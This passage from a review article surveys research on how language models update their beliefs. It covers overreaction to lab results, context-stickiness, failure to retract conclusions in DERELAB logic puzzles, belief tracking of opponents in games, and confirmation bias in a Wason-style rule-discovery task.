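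The researchers estimated the model's beliefs in two ways. GPT-5-mini read the model's reasoning and gave each option, such as each possible solvent, a probability of belonging to the best combination. They also inferred beliefs from how often each option appeared in the experiments the model proposed. They left out the catalyst dataset because its options are proportions in a mixture, which makes beliefs hard to assign. The other six datasets gave 13,484 reasoning traces from 1,350 runs, and the two kinds of belief correlated at 0.76.

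After correction for measurement noise, M was negative and excess movement was positive in every round and under all three prompts. Beliefs inferred from actions gave the same result. Beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as they did later. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to new data and do not entrench their priors.

The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first, because an overconfident prior would also produce a negative M. Suppose a model gives each of its favourite solvents a 60% chance of being best, but such favourites are best only 40% of the time. Even if the model updates perfectly on the results, its beliefs about these solvents will fall on average. This is the reverse of the earlier case, in which first answers were too close to 50%. An overconfident prior would also explain why the first results had the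 largest effect.

Akke and colleagues report the beliefs' Brier score of about 0.30 as a sign of overconfidence in the models or the judge, but the score cannot show whether the priors were overconfident. The researchers counted a third of the options as good, while the beliefs had to add up to 100% across all the options for one ingredient. Most of the options were amino acids, which came in sets of 20. Giving each amino acid 5% expresses no preference, yet it would also score 0.30.

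Another possibility is that the judge's probabilities partly reflect what a model wants to test next. If a model mostly tests one solvent for two or three rounds and then tries another, both kinds of measured belief will shift even if its opinion about the best solvent has not changed. The noise correction assumes that errors in successive readings are unrelated, so it would remove only part of this effect, and a sound reasoner would still appear to overreact. Akke and colleagues have a partial answer. In 35% of the batches, the proposals left out an option with the highest probability, so the judge was not basing its probabilities on the model's choices alone.

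### Stuck near the data

The models kept choosing combinations close to those already tested, so they might still have looked stubborn to someone who saw only the proposed experiments. The only statistical method that stayed closer changes a single ingredient of the best combination found so far. Yet 92% of the reasoning traces mentioned exploring, and the models usually tested the options the traces proposed exploring. The stated intention to explore did not correlate with how unusual or new the resulting combinations were.

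Akke and colleagues call this "context-stickiness", meaning that the models base their choices on whatever data are already in the prompt. Adding a sentence that asked them to consider every candidate changed none of the measures of exploration. But two of the models explored more when they could learn about past results only through a statistical tool instead of a table, and their choices matched their stated intentions more closely. The effect on performance was mixed, and no setup clearly beat the statistical methods on average.

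Murphy found a weaker hint of the same problem. On 92 forecasting questions, a version that kept only its latest written record and search result scored 75.1, compared with 72.7 for the version that kept everything. The difference was just short of statistical significance.

### Why reasoning alone and new data may give opposite results

He et al. found positive scores for chains of thought, while the laboratory study found negative ones. The noise correction does not explain the difference. Noise lowers M, so correcting the earlier scores would make them more positive and widen the gap.

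The difference fits the hypothesis that answers move towards whatever the preceding text mainly supports. In the laboratory task, that text includes a table of results that the model did not write. A few noisy measurements may then outweigh much general chemical knowledge that is not in the text. Kumaran and colleagues also found that models overreacted to contrary advice when they could not see their first answers.

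But the two studies also used different models, judges and questions. He et al. tested yes-or-no claims on models at least a year older, while the models in the laboratory study spread their beliefs over as many as 22 options. A better test would follow one model through a single task and measure its beliefs before the new results arrive, just after it sees them, and after it finishes reasoning. If M were negative when the results arrived and positive during the reasoning, the same model would have both faults, and an average over whole rounds could hide one of them.

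The strength of the evidence may matter too. Akke and colleagues cite card-drawing experiments in which people update too much on weak signals and too little on strong ones, and other experiments in which language models do the same. The single noisy measurement in the laboratory task is a weak signal, so we would expect models to overreact to it, and to underreact when one new fact is enough to overturn a conclusion.

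### Withdrawing a conclusion

*DERELAB* tests this case with logic puzzles. A model receives general rules, a claim, and then further facts one at a time. In an everyday version, the rule might be "birds fly", the claim "this bird flies", and a later fact "this bird is a penguin". The real puzzles use invented words such as "Kitylu", so a model can't rely on facts about real animals. After each fact, the model answers yes, no or unknown, and a fixed procedure determines the correct answer.

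The researchers looked at cases where a model had just answered yes. They defined the bias gap as the model's accuracy when the next fact supports that answer minus its accuracy when the next fact overturns it. The table gives the gap in percentage points for some of the models, on puzzles about rules with exceptions and puzzles about properties that categories inherit from broader ones.

| Model | Rules with exceptions | Inherited properties |
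|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55 | 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9 | 25 |
| Gemma 4 26B | −1 | 31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 1 | 7 |

This gap is the bias that was significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and puzzle type. In the puzzles about exceptions, GPT-5.1 gave up a yes in only 3.5% of the cases where it should have. Gemma 4 26B seemed to lack the bias, with a gap of −1 points, when the researchers used their normal order, asking for the answer first and then whether the new fact had strengthened or weakened the claim. When they reversed the order, its gap rose to 26 points.

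These gaps don't necessarily show confirmation bias. A model that always repeated its last answer, or always said yes, would be right after every supporting fact and wrong after every defeating one. That would produce a gap of 100 points without any preference for favourable evidence. The researchers could separate these habits from confirmation bias by also measuring cases in which a model has answered no and a new fact restores the claim. Repeating an answer also isn't entrenchment as M measures it.

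Some models seemed to understand the new fact and keep their answer anyway. GPT-5-mini correctly recognized 95% of the time that a defeating fact weakened the claim, but corrected its answer only 20% of the time. The unchanged answers were wrong because in these puzzles the exception overrides the rule completely. The two replies don't have to contradict each other, though, since in ordinary speech evidence can weaken a claim and still leave it likely.

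Thinking mode nearly removed the gap in Qwen3-32B. This is hard to reconcile with the simple view that longer reasoning entrenches first answers, although these puzzles have a definite solution that a model can reach step by step.

### Beliefs about an opponent

In a game, each move an opponent makes is evidence about their strategy or hidden cards, and researchers can often calculate how far it should shift a player's beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* compares the calculated shifts with the actual shifts in three models from 2024 and 2025 (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B). The researchers used probes to read the models' beliefs from their internal activity and also asked the models to state their beliefs.

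The internal updates began closer to Bayes' rule than the stated ones, but both got worse as the games went on. In repeated two-player games, the correlation between the internal updates and the correct ones fell to less than half its initial value by the tenth round. In poker and a word game with a hidden impostor, it fell that far in only three turns. Llama 3.1 70B's internal updates were about the right size early in the repeated games but too small later. The opponent's first and latest moves were easier to recover from the model's internal activity than the middle ones.

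In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain studied the same Llama model's stated beliefs in two-player poker. Across 1,084 beliefs, its updates were three to six times too large and barely correlated with the strength of the evidence (about 0.06). It also gave the weakest class of hands a 17% chance when the correct figure was 66%. Yet its beliefs stayed slightly closer to an estimate based on the cards alone than to one that also used the opponent's bets, a pattern the researchers call inertia.

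A model can make large updates and still show inertia if the updates go in nearly random directions and cancel out. Random variation in the numbers it states would look much the same, and the internal measurements suggest that some of the problem may arise when the model states its estimates. So the size of the updates alone doesn't show that the model overvalued the opponent's bets.

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model played 250 games in which both sides could cooperate or defect. Its guess about the opponent before reasoning was almost always inadequate, and reasoning generally made the guess more accurate. But the model tended to settle on a view early, and the researchers infer that it would be unlikely to reconsider a wrong one.

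A model with more accurate beliefs may not play better. Larger models tend to infer hidden quantities from successive clues more accurately, but this does not reliably improve their predictions. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, always choosing the best move given the model's internal belief would have earned more than the model's actual moves in about 95% of the repeated games. When the researchers altered the internal belief directly, the model's play moved in the expected direction in only about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

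### Choosing which evidence to collect

In most of these studies, someone else decides what evidence the model receives. A model that chooses its own tests can get a one-sided picture even if it interprets every result correctly. Jhaveri and colleagues tested for this with a hidden-rule game, which they adapted from a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. A model starts with three numbers that obey the rule, then alternates between guessing the rule and testing three more numbers, for up to 45 turns.

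Suppose the numbers are 2, 4 and 6, and the model guesses that the rule is "even numbers in increasing order". The numbers 8, 10 and 12 fit the guess, but they would get a yes even if the rule were just "increasing order". The numbers 3, 5 and 9 contradict the guess, so a yes would prove it wrong. The researchers measured confirmation bias by the ratio of tests that contradict the current guess to tests that fit it, so a lower ratio means more bias.

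In Wason's study, people whose first announced rule was correct had an average ratio of 1.79, compared with 0.24 for those whose first rule was wrong. The eleven model setups, which used models from 2024 and 2025, had ratios from 0.14 to 0.72. Their success rate at finding the rule ranged from 6% of games (Qwen3-8B without thinking) to 73% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), and setups with higher ratios generally found it more often.

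A low ratio is not always a fault, because a test that fits the guess can refute it if the hidden rule is narrower than the guess. For example, someone who guesses "even numbers" and tests 8, 4 and 2 will get a no if the rule is "even numbers in increasing order". Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that their hidden rules are generally broad, so tests that contradict the guess are usually more informative.

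Thinking mode raised the success rate of Qwen3-32B from 33% to 41% but lowered the ratio for its choice of tests from 0.50 to 0.14. The two smaller Qwen3 models changed in the same way. In *DERELAB*, thinking nearly eliminated Qwen3-32B's bias gap. Thinking therefore seems to have helped the model use the evidence it received without making it look for evidence against its guess.

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two prompts adapted from research on people. Under the first, the model must pick a property of its last test and propose numbers with the opposite property. Under the second, it must find two rules, one for sequences labelled "DAX" and one for all the rest, labelled "MED", so that a result that contradicts its guess about one rule becomes an example of the other. The paper reports that average success rose from 42% to 56%, but those figures match the results for only the six setups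 in which models could think first. In the other five, the average rose from 19% to 25% with the opposites prompt and fell to 13% with the two-rule prompt. A model may need to plan before choosing a test in order to follow such instructions, which would explain why the prompts helped mainly when models could think first.

The researchers then trained models to behave without these prompts as they had with them. On a different puzzle, in which the player must work out which objects activate a machine, the trained models showed less confirmation bias and succeeded more often. They also became better at correcting their own wrong solutions to mathematics problems, where they had no hidden rule to test.
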